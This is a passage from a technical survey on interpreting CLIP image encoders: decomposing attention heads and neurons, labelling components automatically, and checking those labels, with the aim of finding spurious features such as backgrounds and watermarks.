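They kept only the part of each late head's output that lay along its 60 descriptions and mean-ablated the rest of the model's contributions. ImageNet accuracy was 72.8%, close to the original 75.3%. This is weak evidence that the descriptions are right. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the rank of a head's matrix in ViT-L/14 as 64, so a head's outputs can vary in only about 64 independent directions, and any 60 independent directions would cover most of that space. Still, the ChatGPT descriptions gave higher accuracy than common English words or random vectors at every list length from 10 to 60.

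Ranking by variance also makes rare features harder to find. If a feature adds a vector of length s to a fraction p of the images, its variance is s²p(1 − p). To have the same variance as a feature in half the images, a logo in one image per thousand would need a vector about 16 times as long. It is therefore better to search for such a logo by running TextSpan on a collection where it is common.

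### Clear heads and mixed heads

The table shows four of the 64 late heads in ViT-L/14, with layers numbered from 0 to 23.

| Head | Subjects of its first five descriptions | Apparent role |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 21, head 11 | Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus, Seoul | geographic location |
| Layer 22, head 8 | the letters V, F, D, T and X | letters |
| Layer 21, head 2 | a woman, a man, children, dogs, a baby | mostly people |
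| Layer 21, head 4 | dogs, a bridge, the letter R, dramatic skies, castle walls | none |

The letters head would be an obvious place to look for logos or watermarks. Head 4 in layer 21 is much harder to use, because removing it to suppress printed text would also remove whatever it contributes about dogs and bridges.

Gandelsman and colleagues consider three explanations for mixed heads: the head may have no coherent role, the pool may lack the right description, or the head may have a role only in combination with other heads. A list of descriptions isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) uses language models as judges to score how consistently a head's descriptions share one concept. This score separates clear heads from mixed ones, but it doesn't explain why a head is mixed.

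### Removing location heads on Waterbirds

Gandelsman and colleagues then used the descriptions to reduce CLIP's known reliance on backgrounds in Waterbirds. They read the TextSpan output, assigned each head a role by hand, and mean-ablated the direct contributions of all heads they had marked as "geolocation" or "image-location". They do not list these heads or say how many there were. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times, and reported the best result. All classification was zero-shot.

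| Model | Worst group, all heads | Location heads removed | Best of five random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |

ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy rose by 25.2 points, and its overall accuracy rose from 73.1% to 84.2%. But one of the random removals raised its worst-group accuracy by ten points, so part of such a gain can come from disturbing the model in almost any way. The advantage over the best random removal was 15.2 points for ViT-L/14 and only about five or six for the other two models.

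The results for each group show that the background still mattered after the removal.

| Group (ViT-L/14) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds over water | 93.1% | 92.1% |
| Waterbirds over land | 66.2% | 77.8% |
| Landbirds over water | 47.7% | 72.9% |
| Landbirds over land | 94.8% | 94.9% |

The gap between the two backgrounds roughly halved, from 47.1 points to 22.0 for landbirds and from 26.9 to 14.3 for waterbirds. The remaining gap means that either other heads also carry background information, or it reaches the embedding by a route that these contributions leave out. In ViT-H/14, the removal also lowered accuracy on waterbirds over water from 69.8% to 62.3%.

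The experiment used group labels only to score the result, but relied on human knowledge of the spurious feature throughout. The researchers already knew that the background was the problem in Waterbirds. They wrote the prompts for the text pool and extended it by hand, decided which lists of descriptions amounted to a location role, and chose to remove that role rather than, for example, colour or texture. Nothing in the 64 lists TextSpan produced indicated that location was a spurious feature. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a person who already suspects a feature can find heads that carry it, but it doesn't show that the method would have uncovered the background bias in a dataset nobody had examined.

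### Adding gender and age to the text pool

Researchers can also add concepts related to a suspected bias directly to TextSpan's pool of descriptions. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) added 42 occupations and six gender and age categories in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*. They studied an OpenCLIP ViT-L/14 on 25,416 photographs from FACET, a benchmark that labels people's occupation, apparent gender and age. They selected heads by comparing each head's average output for an occupation with text embeddings of that occupation and of the demographic categories, and used TextSpan as a separate check.

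Their measure of bias, Cramér's V, is 0 when the predicted occupation is unrelated to gender among people with the same true occupation, and 1 when the relation is as strong as possible. Mean-ablating four heads lowered the average V from 0.381 to 0.362 and raised accuracy from 64.3% to 64.7%. Ablating random heads from the same layers left the average V at 0.381. In the occupations they examined closely, most of the effect came from one head in the last layer. Ablating that head alone raised the share of female doctors classified as doctors from 13.4% to 26.3%.

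However, accuracy on nurses fell by 5.4 points when all four heads were removed. Removing them shifted predictions from "nurse" towards "doctor" but did not make the classifier neutral. For age, removing three heads barely changed the measure (0.224 to 0.222), so information about age may be spread over many heads, or the selection method may have missed the right ones.

Yasser and colleagues chose their selection thresholds from a grid of 2,400 settings by minimising Cramér's V on the same images they used for the final result. They did no such search for the random heads, which makes the comparison less strict than it looks. Some of the small overall improvement may therefore come from the search, but the effect on female doctors is probably too large to explain this way.

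### Following a neuron through later heads

The MLPs contain many more neurons than there are attention heads, but the neurons look unimportant when the embedding is written as a sum of direct effects. The embedding comes from the class token, so a neuron's direct effect includes only what it adds to that token, and in CLIP this is nearly the same for every image. What a neuron adds to a patch reaches the embedding only if a later attention head carries it to the class token.

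Switching off a neuron and running the rest of the network would capture every route from it to the output, but many neurons encode the same concept, and later parts of the network can compensate for a missing one. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) therefore calculate only the part of the effect that passes through later attention heads.

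Suppose a neuron in layer l has activation p(i) on token i and adds p(i)w to that token, where w is a fixed vector. Putting this into the formula for attention and adding up the later layers l′ gives the second-order effect,

φ = Σ p(i) α(i, l′, h) · P W(l′, h) w,

where the sum runs over all tokens i, all heads h and all layers l′ after l. The product p(i)α(i, l′, h) is a number that depends on the image. It is large when the neuron is active on a patch to which a later head gives a high weight. The vector P W(l′, h) w is the same for every image.

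In OpenAI's ViT-B/32, these effects were largest in layers 8 to 10 of 12. Mean-ablating the second-order effects of all neurons in layer 9 reduced ImageNet accuracy to 29.6%. Mean-ablating the neurons' activations reduced it only to 52.3%, and Gandelsman and colleagues attribute this smaller drop to compensation by the rest of the network.

Individual neurons had a significant effect on fewer than 2% of images. When the researchers kept each neuron's effect only on the images where it was largest and used its average elsewhere, accuracy hardly changed. Replacing the effect on only the 100 images where it was largest lowered accuracy significantly. Someone searching for spurious features can therefore see most of what a neuron does for ImageNet classification by looking at the few images where its effect is largest.

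A neuron's effect can point in different directions on different images, because different heads may carry it. The main direction explained 48.2% of the variance in layer 9, compared with 11.0% for the effects of changing the activations directly. Replacing every neuron's effect with its main direction, scaled for each image, barely reduced accuracy. But slightly more than half of the variance lies outside that direction, and average accuracy on ImageNet is a poor way to tell whether the rest contains a rare artifact.

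Gandelsman and colleagues then wrote each main direction as a weighted sum of a few text embeddings, much as SpLiCE does for whole images, but they allowed negative weights. One neuron's top words included "snowy" and "frost". Another's included "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images that activated it most strongly showed both cars and boats. Superposition would produce such mixing, which can create spurious cues because a boat in the picture may add to the score for a car.

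They used these mixtures to make misleading images. For a pair of classes such as dog and deer, they took the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that best matched the difference between the two prompts, and collected the words with the most weight in those neurons. A language model combined the words into image descriptions, and a text-to-image model produced the pictures. They removed faulty pictures by hand. On average, 22.7% of the dog pictures made the classifier choose "deer", compared with 0.3% when the words came from random neurons and 3.3% when they were the words closest to the difference between the prompts. For four other pairs, the method succeeded on 5% to 8% of images.

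These success rates are low, but unlike the Waterbirds experiment, the method needs only the names of two classes, so it can suggest misleading cues that nobody suspected. It also tests those cues on new images.

### ResNets and encoders other than CLIP

The sum over layers doesn't work for CLIP's ResNet encoders, because a ResNet applies ReLU after each addition. ReLU(3 − 5) is 0, but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−5) is 3, so the layers' contributions no longer add up to the output. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (Bu and Gandelsman, 2025) therefore decomposes only the final step, where an attention layer pools the last feature maps into the embedding. Each component pairs one neuron with one attention head.

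In the ResNet RN50x16, describing every neuron-head pair by a single direction left ImageNet accuracy unchanged at 70.7%. This follows from the algebra. A neuron's activation on each patch is a number, and each head multiplies it by a fixed vector, so the pair's contribution can vary only along that vector. Using one direction to describe each neuron's contribution summed over all heads lowered accuracy to 66.9%, and using four directions per neuron gave only 70.0%. A neuron in this model therefore has several distinct effects, depending on the head. Most pairs mattered little, and keeping only the top 20% lowered accuracy by about 5%.

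A neuron paired with an attention head can be more specific than the neuron alone. One neuron responded most to butterflies, and its pair with head 21 responded most to clothing with butterflies on it. But many pairs still respond to unrelated things. The method also covers only the last layer, so it cannot examine the early feature maps responsible for the logo's effect in the truck experiment by Kauffmann and colleagues.

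Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024), in *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, extended the approach to transformers that have no text encoder. Their program works backwards from the model's output and, wherever an operation is linear, splits the output into contributions from individual components. They train one linear map per component so that the mapped contributions add up to a vector close to CLIP's embedding of the same image. A penalty keeps each map close to a rotation, which preserves the relative size of features within a component.

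The resulting descriptions are approximate. DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet's class labels, has its own vector for each class, so the researchers could describe its components both directly with those vectors and through CLIP. On average, only 18.5% of the top ten descriptions from the two methods matched exactly.

Balasubramanian and colleagues also found that many components encoded the same feature and some responded strongly to no feature, so they stopped giving each component a single role. They describe a feature by a short list of words, which for location was sea, beach, forest, desert, city, sky and marsh. A component scores highly if its contribution within the space of those words rises and falls with that of the whole embedding.

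On Waterbirds, Balasubramanian and colleagues mean-ablated the ten components with the highest scores for location relative to their scores for birds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4% for a CLIP ViT-B/16, from 73.3% to 81.5% for DeiT, and from 96.7% to 97.8% for DINOv2, which learns without captions or class labels. The gain for CLIP is about twice what Gandelsman and colleagues got with the same architecture. Scoring may select better heads than reading descriptions does, but the datasets also differed, because Balasubramanian and colleagues discarded backgrounds that already contained birds. A person still had to name location as the feature to remove.

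### Few heads, fixed words and untested contributions

The late layers of ViT-L/14 have 64 heads for all the concepts CLIP represents, so most heads must represent several. Gentile and colleagues use singular value decomposition to split a head's matrix into up to 64 pairs of input and output directions, each pair with a strength. They then describe each direction with a few text embeddings. In layer 22, they described the strongest direction of head 7 with winter clothing, bare trees and late December, while TextSpan had described a head with the same number by all four seasons.

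This method uses only the model's weights, so it doesn't disadvantage features that appear in few images. However, the weights show what a head could contribute, not how often it does. The algorithm that picks the words also favours words similar to those it has already chosen. This makes descriptions easier to read, but it could give a misleadingly coherent description to a direction that mixes two unrelated things.

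All these methods depend on the words in the pool, and a description can miss the important part of a feature. In the butterfly example, the pair's direction was much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing", and none of the words in its description referred to clothing. Bu and Gandelsman recognised the clothing from the pair's strongest images. Artifacts without a common name, such as a scanner's exposure, would be even harder to describe, because CLIP's text encoder may have no suitable direction for them. For such features, looking at the images with the largest contributions is more useful than reading the descriptions.

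Finally, a contribution is a term in a sum, and calculating it doesn't change the network. Suppose a head in layer 21 adds information about the background to the class token, and an MLP or head in layer 22 uses it. Removing the first head's direct contribution, as in the Waterbirds experiment, leaves the later component's contribution unchanged. The second-order analysis includes one more step but ignores how neurons change the attention weights and affect each other. A large contribution from a letters head to the "garbage truck" score is therefore a good reason to test the logo. Seeing how the prediction responds requires changing the image or rerunning the network without the head.

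## Giving each component a name automatically

TextSpan left only 64 attention heads, few enough for one person to check by hand, but learned dictionaries are much larger. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders with 30,000 latents on the class token of CLIP's last layer. For ViT-L/14, 17,455 latents were active on at least 20 images. Inspecting them all at one minute each would take about 290 hours. Automatic labels let someone search such a dictionary for words like "text" or "hospital".

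Most labeling procedures start from the images that activate a component most strongly. Others start from the component's direction and need no images. Both can give a spurious feature a misleading name, but for different reasons.

### Captions and word lists

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, which writes a caption for each neuron.

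1. Find the 15 images that activate the neuron most, and mark the regions where its activation is above a high threshold.
2. Pass these regions, E, to a captioning model. It proposes 50 descriptions and estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would describe the regions with d.
3. Use a language model to estimate p(d), the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all.
4. Output the description with the highest log p(d | E) − 0.2 log p(d).

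The last term favours specific descriptions. In an invented example, "colourful objects" has p(d | E) = 0.10 and p(d) = 0.05, which gives a score of −1.70. "Printed letters" has p(d | E) = 0.08 but p(d) = 0.002, which gives −1.28, so it scores higher despite being slightly less probable for these images.

MILAN can find spurious features that have common names. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on ten ImageNet classes after writing the correct class name in the corner of half the training images. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units they examined. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy on test images with random class names by 4.9 points. The gain was 3.1 points when the researchers chose how many units to delete without using such images. They also looked at classifiers trained on ImageNet with all faces blurred. By searching the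 descriptions for words about faces, they found 142 face neurons, compared with 213 in classifiers trained on the ordinary images. Some seemed to respond mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

However, MILAN's captioning model learned from 60,000 human descriptions of neurons in seven networks, none of them a CLIP encoder. *CoSy* (2024), a benchmark for neuron descriptions, lists this dependence on a curated dataset as a limitation. On unfamiliar material, MILAN sometimes gave vague captions, such as "similar color patterns" for sea life. It also sometimes described the surroundings instead of the marked region, which is a serious error when checking whether a neuron responds to an object or its background.

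*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for human descriptions by using CLIP to match neurons to words from a list of 20,000 common English words. Its inputs are the network, a collection of unlabeled images and the word list.

1. Compute the dot product of every image embedding with every word embedding. For each image x, convert the results into probabilities p(t | x) over the words t.
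2. Record the neuron's activation on every image, averaged over positions in the image.
3. Give each of the 100 most activating images a weight r(x), which falls from 0.998 for the first image to 0.97 for the last.
4. Output the word with the highest value of Σ log(1 + r(x)(p(t | x) − 1)) − log p(t), where p(t) measures how well the word fits the neurons of that layer in general.

A word loses about 6.2 points if CLIP gives it almost no probability on the top image and about 3.5 points for the same mismatch on the hundredth image, so a few odd images do not rule it out.

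CLIP-Dissect needs no training and labeled five layers of a ResNet-50 in about four minutes. But it averages each neuron's activations over positions, which discards information about where the neuron was active. It missed that one early neuron responded to white backgrounds. It also labeled another neuron "underwater", as human annotators did, when the neuron probably responded to blue. An auditor checking a fish classifier might accept "underwater" as a reasonable feature, whereas the label "blue" would lead them to test pictures of fish on a blue cloth.

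The label can also name something that none of the images show. CLIP-Dissect found the correct species for 22 of 59 bird neurons using CIFAR-100, an image collection with no birds. For one heron neuron, the images that activated it most strongly included dolphins and dinosaurs. Labeling concepts missing from the images is useful when the collection is incomplete, but it means that a label doesn't always describe the pictures displayed next to it.

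### The SemanticLens score

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, average the images before comparing them with any text. They take a component's most activating images and crop each to the region that matters for the component. A separate CLIP-style model, the labeler, embeds the crops. The mean embedding x̄ represents the component, and on ImageNet about 30 images were enough for it to settle. Each candidate label with text embedding t then gets the score

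s(t) = cos(x̄, t) − cos(x̄, t₀),

where t₀ is the embedding of an empty prompt. The output is the label with the highest score, or no label if every score is below a threshold.

A latent might respond to a photo agency's watermark. All the cosines in this example are invented, and the empty prompt has a cosine of 0.21.

| Candidate label | Cosine with x̄ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| truck | 0.19 | −0.02 |
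| lettering | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| stock-photo watermark | 0.31 | 0.10 |

The latent gets the right label if "stock-photo watermark" is on the list. Without that entry, it is labeled "lettering", or stays unlabeled if the threshold is 0.05. If the list contains only object names, the best match is "truck", which fits worse than an empty prompt.

Subtracting the empty prompt's cosine never changes which label comes first, because it lowers all of a latent's scores by the same amount. It does affect which labels pass the threshold and how latents compare with each other. Suppose another latent's best label has a cosine of 0.26 and the empty prompt has 0.27. The label's raw cosine is higher than the 0.24 for "lettering", but its score is −0.01, so the label is uninformative.

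Averaging helps identify a watermark only if the top images differ in other ways. In an idealised example, each of 30 embeddings has an object part of length 0.9 and a watermark part of length 0.3. If the 30 objects have perpendicular directions, the object part of the mean shrinks to 0.9/√30 ≈ 0.16, while the watermark part stays at 0.3. The mean then has a cosine of 0.88 with the watermark direction. If every image shows a truck, the object part stays at 0.9, so the mean has a cosine of 0.95 with the truck direction and 0.32 with the watermark direction, and the latent gets the label "truck". This usually happens with spurious features because they tend to occur with one class. Collecting the top images from a broad dataset as well as from the application's own data makes a shared object less likely.

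Cropping can also remove the truck, but it requires a reliable map of where the component responds. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues had to approximate these maps for vision transformers. A class-token latent has a single activation for the whole image, so it has no activation map to crop by.

The vocabulary clearly affected the labels when they examined an ImageNet classifier. For some components relevant to the class "ox", no label fit better than the empty prompt. These components responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which occur alongside oxen in the dataset. The standard label list for SemanticLens is long, with entries for "lettering texture" and "chinese text", but it has none for watermarks. It includes "man", "woman" and "baby" but no ethnic groups. An empty label is therefore useful, and better than a forced match. Once someone has thought of the missing word,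 the same score can be used to search for components that fit it. They embedded "watermark" as a query, ranked all components by their fit to it, and found several that responded to watermarks and other overlaid text.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues applied this score to their CLIP latents, using the class names of ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, as labels. Many latents matched these names poorly, including those for clip art, scenes rendered for video games, and US states. A style such as clip art could easily be a spurious feature in a classifier for photographs, but a list of object names doesn't include a label for it.

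### Reading the name from the direction

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, do not look at images when they name a latent. They train an L1 autoencoder on CLIP's image embeddings and embed 20,000 common English words with CLIP's own text encoder. Each latent then gets the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the latent's own direction. (The paper's formula says "arg min", which would select the least similar word, but its text and diagram both describe the highest similarity.)

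The method is simple and fast. An object that happens to appear in all the top images doesn't enter the calculation, but it can still affect the name indirectly. For example, if a watermark appears almost only on trucks in the autoencoder's training data, a single latent may learn a direction that mixes the two.

This naming method also requires directions in the same space as the text embeddings. A direction from the last layer's class token must first pass through CLIP's final normalisation and projection. Comparing a middle-layer direction with the text embeddings is less reliable, since later layers can change what the direction contributes.

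As Rao and colleagues describe it, the method always returns a word, even when none in the vocabulary fits well. They show this with two latents for different kinds of bridge, both of which had names based on "bridge". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each latent got the more specific name. When they removed "bridge", the names became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a prominent bridge of the corresponding kind. An auditor who saw "lisbon" might suspect that the encoder relies on location, when the latent responds to a suspension bridge. A watermark latent could similarly be named after something that agencies often photograph. Rao and colleagues found that names were more accurate when the cosine was higher, so requiring a minimum cosine would remove some of these errors.

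Even rough names can be enough to separate an object from its background. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier on a version of Waterbirds in which every training image had the matching background, and limited it to five latents per class. They then kept only the latents related to birds. Accuracy rose from 71.3% to 86.6% for landbirds over water and from 57.5% to 71.3% for waterbirds over land, and fell by less than two points on the other groups. However, the classifier used very few latents, and the researchers already knew which feature to look for, as with the location heads.

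### Asking a multimodal language model

A language model that accepts images can write longer labels and doesn't need a word list. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) uses such a model to build an interpretable classifier from CLIP embeddings.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder and collect the top images for each latent.
2. Ask the multimodal model to describe, for each image, the visual features that help to identify its category.
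3. Ask a language model to summarise the descriptions into candidate labels that are useful for the classification task.
4. Ask it to score the labels, giving high scores only to those that are visible, help to distinguish the classes and are "free of shortcuts", such as descriptions of the background.
5. Discard the labels with low scores.

This design is reasonable for a classifier that people should be able to trust, but wrong for an audit. The question in step 2 focuses the descriptions on the object. One or two descriptions might mention a watermark, but a summary of 20 descriptions of trucks will most likely be about trucks. Step 4 then removes many of the spurious features that remain.

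Discarding a label doesn't remove the feature from the encoder, and it may not remove it from the new classifier either. Gong and colleagues rebuild each image embedding from the text embeddings of the remaining labels. With ViT-L/14, their classifier averaged 86.97% over 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for an ordinary linear probe. Since the rebuilt embeddings retain nearly all the useful information, they may well retain some shortcuts under other labels.

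An audit should change the instructions. The prompt can ask what the images have in common apart from their main subject, and tell the model to check borders, corners, printed text, background, lighting, image quality and the people in the picture. The audit can also reverse the scoring so that labels describing shortcuts rank highest. Leaving the class name out of the prompt helps, because a model told that the images are supposed to be trucks is likely to write about trucks.

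Contrasting images also improve the labels. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues describe FALCON, which uses images that look similar to the top ones but activate the component only weakly. If trucks with the mark activate a latent and trucks without it do not, "truck" is no longer a plausible label. They also describe MAIA, in which a vision-language model chooses tools, such as collecting or cropping images, and tests several hypotheses before it answers. MAIA takes more computation per component, so it is better suited to a shortlist than to a whole dictionary.

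### When the labeler has the same blind spot

CLIP-Dissect, SemanticLens and Discover-then-Name all use a CLIP-style model to connect images or directions with words, and in Discover-then-Name this is also the model under study. If the model under study places pictures with a certain logo close to "garbage truck" because of the web captions it learned from, a labeler trained on similar captions may do the same. It may then label the logo latent "garbage truck", which would make the spurious latent look legitimate. Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that spurious correlations and ambiguous language may affect their own labeler, MobileCLIP-S2.

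A different architecture gives little protection if the training data are similar. A multimodal language model may not help either, because its image encoder is often related to CLIP. A better approach is to combine sources with different weaknesses, such as a CLIP-based label, the output of a text-recognition program on the top images, and metadata such as the hospital or website each image came from. The metadata might show, for example, that 28 of a latent's top 30 images come from one hospital, which is useful to know whatever the label is. In specialised fields, a general labeler may lack the right vocabulary. For skin lesions, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues used a CLIP model made for that domain.

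### What to store beside each label

The images should come from several levels of activation. Oikarinen and Weng looked at random images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% for the neurons that were easiest to interpret. Labels usually fitted the top 0.1% well, but many images at the lower levels were only loosely related to them. Labels for colours held up better than those for more complex concepts. The fit gets worse partly because some concepts are rare. If a concept appears in only 50 of 50,000 images, at least 90% of the top 1% must show something else. The lower levels are still informative. For example, if a latent labeled "truck" is moderately active on images of kitchens and dogs with the same mark in the corner, it is probably responding to the mark. The record should also include a few similar images that do not activate the latent.

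The runner-up labels show how close the decision was. In the example above, the second-place label, "lettering", supports the same interpretation as "stock-photo watermark". If "truck" and "lettering" had been 0.01 apart, the choice between them would have been nearly arbitrary, and someone searching the dictionary for text would have missed the latent half the time. Storing the top five or ten labels and searching all of them reduces this risk and adds very little storage or search time.

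Each score should be recorded with its procedure, labeler, vocabulary and image collection, because a 0.16 from CLIP-Dissect and a 0.16 from SemanticLens measure different things. For SemanticLens, the mean embedding x̄ is also worth keeping, because someone who later thinks of a new artifact, such as a particular agency's mark, can embed its name and score every latent again without running the encoder on any images.

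## Checking that a name fits its component

A labeling procedure returns the best of its candidate labels, which may still be wrong. The score that selected the label is weak evidence, because it usually comes from the same images or the same CLIP-style model that suggested it. An independent check can answer one of three questions:

- Does the label predict where the component is active, on images that played no part in choosing it?
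- Do new images of the labeled concept activate the component?
- Which part of an image causes the activation?

Different tests of a label can give different results. Suppose a latent responds to a photo agency's watermark but has the label "truck" because its top images all show trucks. On more photographs from that agency, "truck" may predict the latent's activity quite well. Newly generated images of trucks without the watermark would not activate it, and painting over the watermark in a real photograph would switch it off.

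### Generating images from the label

*CoSy* introduced a test that uses the label as a prompt for a text-to-image model. The network then processes the generated images and a control set of ordinary photographs. The main score is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If each generated image is paired with each control, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the generated image activates the component more. A perfect label scores 1 and an irrelevant one about 0.5. A second score divides the difference in mean activation between the two sets by the standard deviation on the controls.

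Kopf and colleagues checked the test on the output neurons of ImageNet classifiers, where the right label is known. For ResNet18, *CoSy* reports an average AUROC of 0.98 for the true class names and 0.47 for random ones. *LINE* (2026), a newer method that labels neurons with a language model, uses the same benchmark.

Output neurons are an easy case because they respond to whole objects that image generators draw well. Sparse latents and small marks need two adjustments. First, ties should count as half, since a sparse latent is exactly zero on most images and ties are common. The formula printed in *CoSy* gives ties no credit, which could push an irrelevant label's score far below 0.5. Second, the maximum of each activation map should replace the average over all positions that *CoSy* uses. If a watermark latent has an activation of 5 on one of 196 patches and 0 elsewhere, its average is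 only 0.026.

A high AUROC shows that the concept is enough to activate the component, but the component may respond to other things too. Suppose a latent responds to all printed text, and 5% of the control photographs contain some. Images generated from the label "watermark" all activate it, so the AUROC is about 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.975, the same as the better label "printed text" would score. The test is more sensitive to labels that are too broad. If a latent responds only to watermarks but is labeled "printed text", perhaps half of the generated images would activate it, giving an AUROC of 0.75.

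*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes tests for whether a metric detects such errors. The extra labels test compares a perfect concept with one that covers all the right images and an equal number of wrong ones. A good metric should give the second concept a lower score. The missing labels test checks for the opposite error, using a concept that leaves out some of the right images.

### Predicting activations from the label

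Using a component's label to predict its activations on real images can show what else activates it. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method for doing this from research on language models.

1. Divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid and have a captioning model describe every square.
2. Show a language model the captions from five strongly activating images, with the latent's activation on each square from 0 to 10, and ask what the latent responds to.
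3. Give the model its own answer and the captions from ten other images, five strongly activating and five random. Ask it to predict the activation on all 160 squares.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

This correlation is the autointerpretability score. It averaged 0.35 in one setup with a DINOv2 encoder, and shuffling the captions lowered it to −0.01, so the captions contain useful information.

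A label can score well and still leave something out. The language model labelled one latent "green vegetation", and this label scored 0.76. But the captions the model was given in step 2 included a square of blue sky with an activation of 6, the same as for a leaf, while two squares of feathers had an activation of 3. The latent may respond to whatever is behind the bird. "Green vegetation" could still score well because much of the scoring task is to tell strongly activating images from random ones.

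The method is poorly suited to small marks. A square covers a sixteenth of the image, and the captioning model is prompted to describe textures, shapes and colours. If the caption for a truck's door omits a faint watermark, the language model cannot include it in the label or use it to predict activations. Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that a low score may result from poor captions or a weak language model instead of an uninterpretable latent.

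Segmentation masks can be used to check a label without captions. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation model to mark the patches that match a label, then compares them with the patches where the latent is active. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of patches in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

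For example, suppose a latent is active on four patches of a watermark on a truck's door. If the mask for "watermark" covers those four patches and one more, the IoU is 4/5 = 0.8. If the mask for "truck" covers 100 patches including those four, the IoU is 4/100 = 0.04. IoU can therefore separate two concepts that always appear in the same images, as long as the segmentation model can find the watermark and the latent is active at the watermark's position.

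### Labels from steering on a blank image

Ferrando and colleagues also developed a way to label latents without example images. They feed a white image to the vision encoder of a multimodal language model and add one latent's direction, multiplied by a fixed strength, to the activations at every position in one layer. The label comes from the language model's description of the image. This takes one run per latent, whereas finding top images requires processing a whole image collection first.

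This was tested on the image encoders of Gemma 3 and InternVL3-14B. Gemma 3 uses a version of SigLIP, which stayed frozen while the language model was trained to use it. InternVL3-14B uses InternViT, which was trained together with its language model. Neither is an OpenAI CLIP encoder, so the results may not transfer exactly to CLIP. The dictionaries were top-k autoencoders with 8,192 latents, trained on ImageNet with 25 latents active per patch.

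For comparison, the same language models labeled each latent from its top five images. One version masked every patch where the latent was inactive, and the other showed the whole image with a green heatmap over the active patches. A combined method showed the top images while adding the latent's direction. The table gives the AUROC on images generated from each label.

| Encoder and layer | Steering only | Top images, masks | Top images, heatmaps | Combined, masks | Combined, heatmaps |
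|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, middle | 0.675 | 0.723 | 0.791 | 0.788 | 0.838 |
| Gemma 3, later | 0.773 | 0.782 | 0.857 | 0.810 | 0.908 |
| InternVL3, middle | 0.655 | 0.768 | 0.775 | 0.823 | 0.833 |

Steering alone had the lowest AUROC in every case, and the combined method always improved on top images alone. The average activation on the generated images differed widely between methods. In Gemma's middle layer, it was 0.324 for labels from steering and 0.505 for the combined method with heatmaps. IoU and a CLIP-based similarity between the label and the top images differed much less between methods. The methods' IoUs were all between 0.18 and 0.23, and labels from random directions reached about 0.15.

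The random directions controlled for the possibility that the prompt, not the latent, determines the label. On 1,000 latents from Gemma's middle layer, steering with the real directions gave an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.44 for random directions of the same length. The labels therefore depend on the latent on average, but individual labels can still come from the language model. When Ferrando and colleagues gave the largest Gemma model the white image without steering, it described a stylised bird in flight. The two smaller models correctly described a blank image, although their steering labels were worse overall. Labels that resemble the unsteered answer are therefore suspect, so it helps to record that answer first.

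Steering also gives different evidence from top images, so agreement between the two is informative. Steering shows how the language model describes a direction, which may not match what activates the latent in photographs. Top-image labels had a higher AUROC when they resembled the steering label for the same latent, so an auditor could start manual inspection with the latents whose two labels disagree.

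### How backgrounds get animal labels

Ferrando and colleagues examined such disagreements in the 300 latents with the largest difference in IoU between the steering label and the top-image label. In many cases, the steering label accurately described a background, while the top-image label named an animal in front of it, an error they call contextual bias. For one latent, the top-image label was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while the steering label described thin, intertwining branches with small dark berries.

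They then had Gemma 3 27B sort the labels into background, animal and other, and counted how often steering gave a background label where another method gave an animal label.

| Method | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Top images, heatmaps | 125 | 125 |
| Top images, masks | 23 | 19 |
| Combined, heatmaps | 116 | 117 |
| Combined, masks | 12 | 13 |

With heatmaps, this happened for more than 40% of the 300 latents. For Gemma, the paper reports 125 cases as 47.7%, but 125 out of 300 is 41.7%, the percentage it gives for InternVL3. Steering cannot have errors in this comparison because its own labels define which latents count as background.

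The 300 latents were chosen for large disagreement, so the 41.7% rate does not apply to all latents. If all 125 cases are real errors, the error rate among the 7,690 live latents in Gemma's middle-layer dictionary is at least 1.6%. Nobody has counted the errors among the rest. The training data, ImageNet, contain many animals, so other image collections may produce different mistakes.

Even a low rate of this error would matter in a search for spurious features, because the error makes a background latent look legitimate. In a bird classifier, a latent for branches or open water that was labeled "bird" would be mistaken for a feature the classifier should use.

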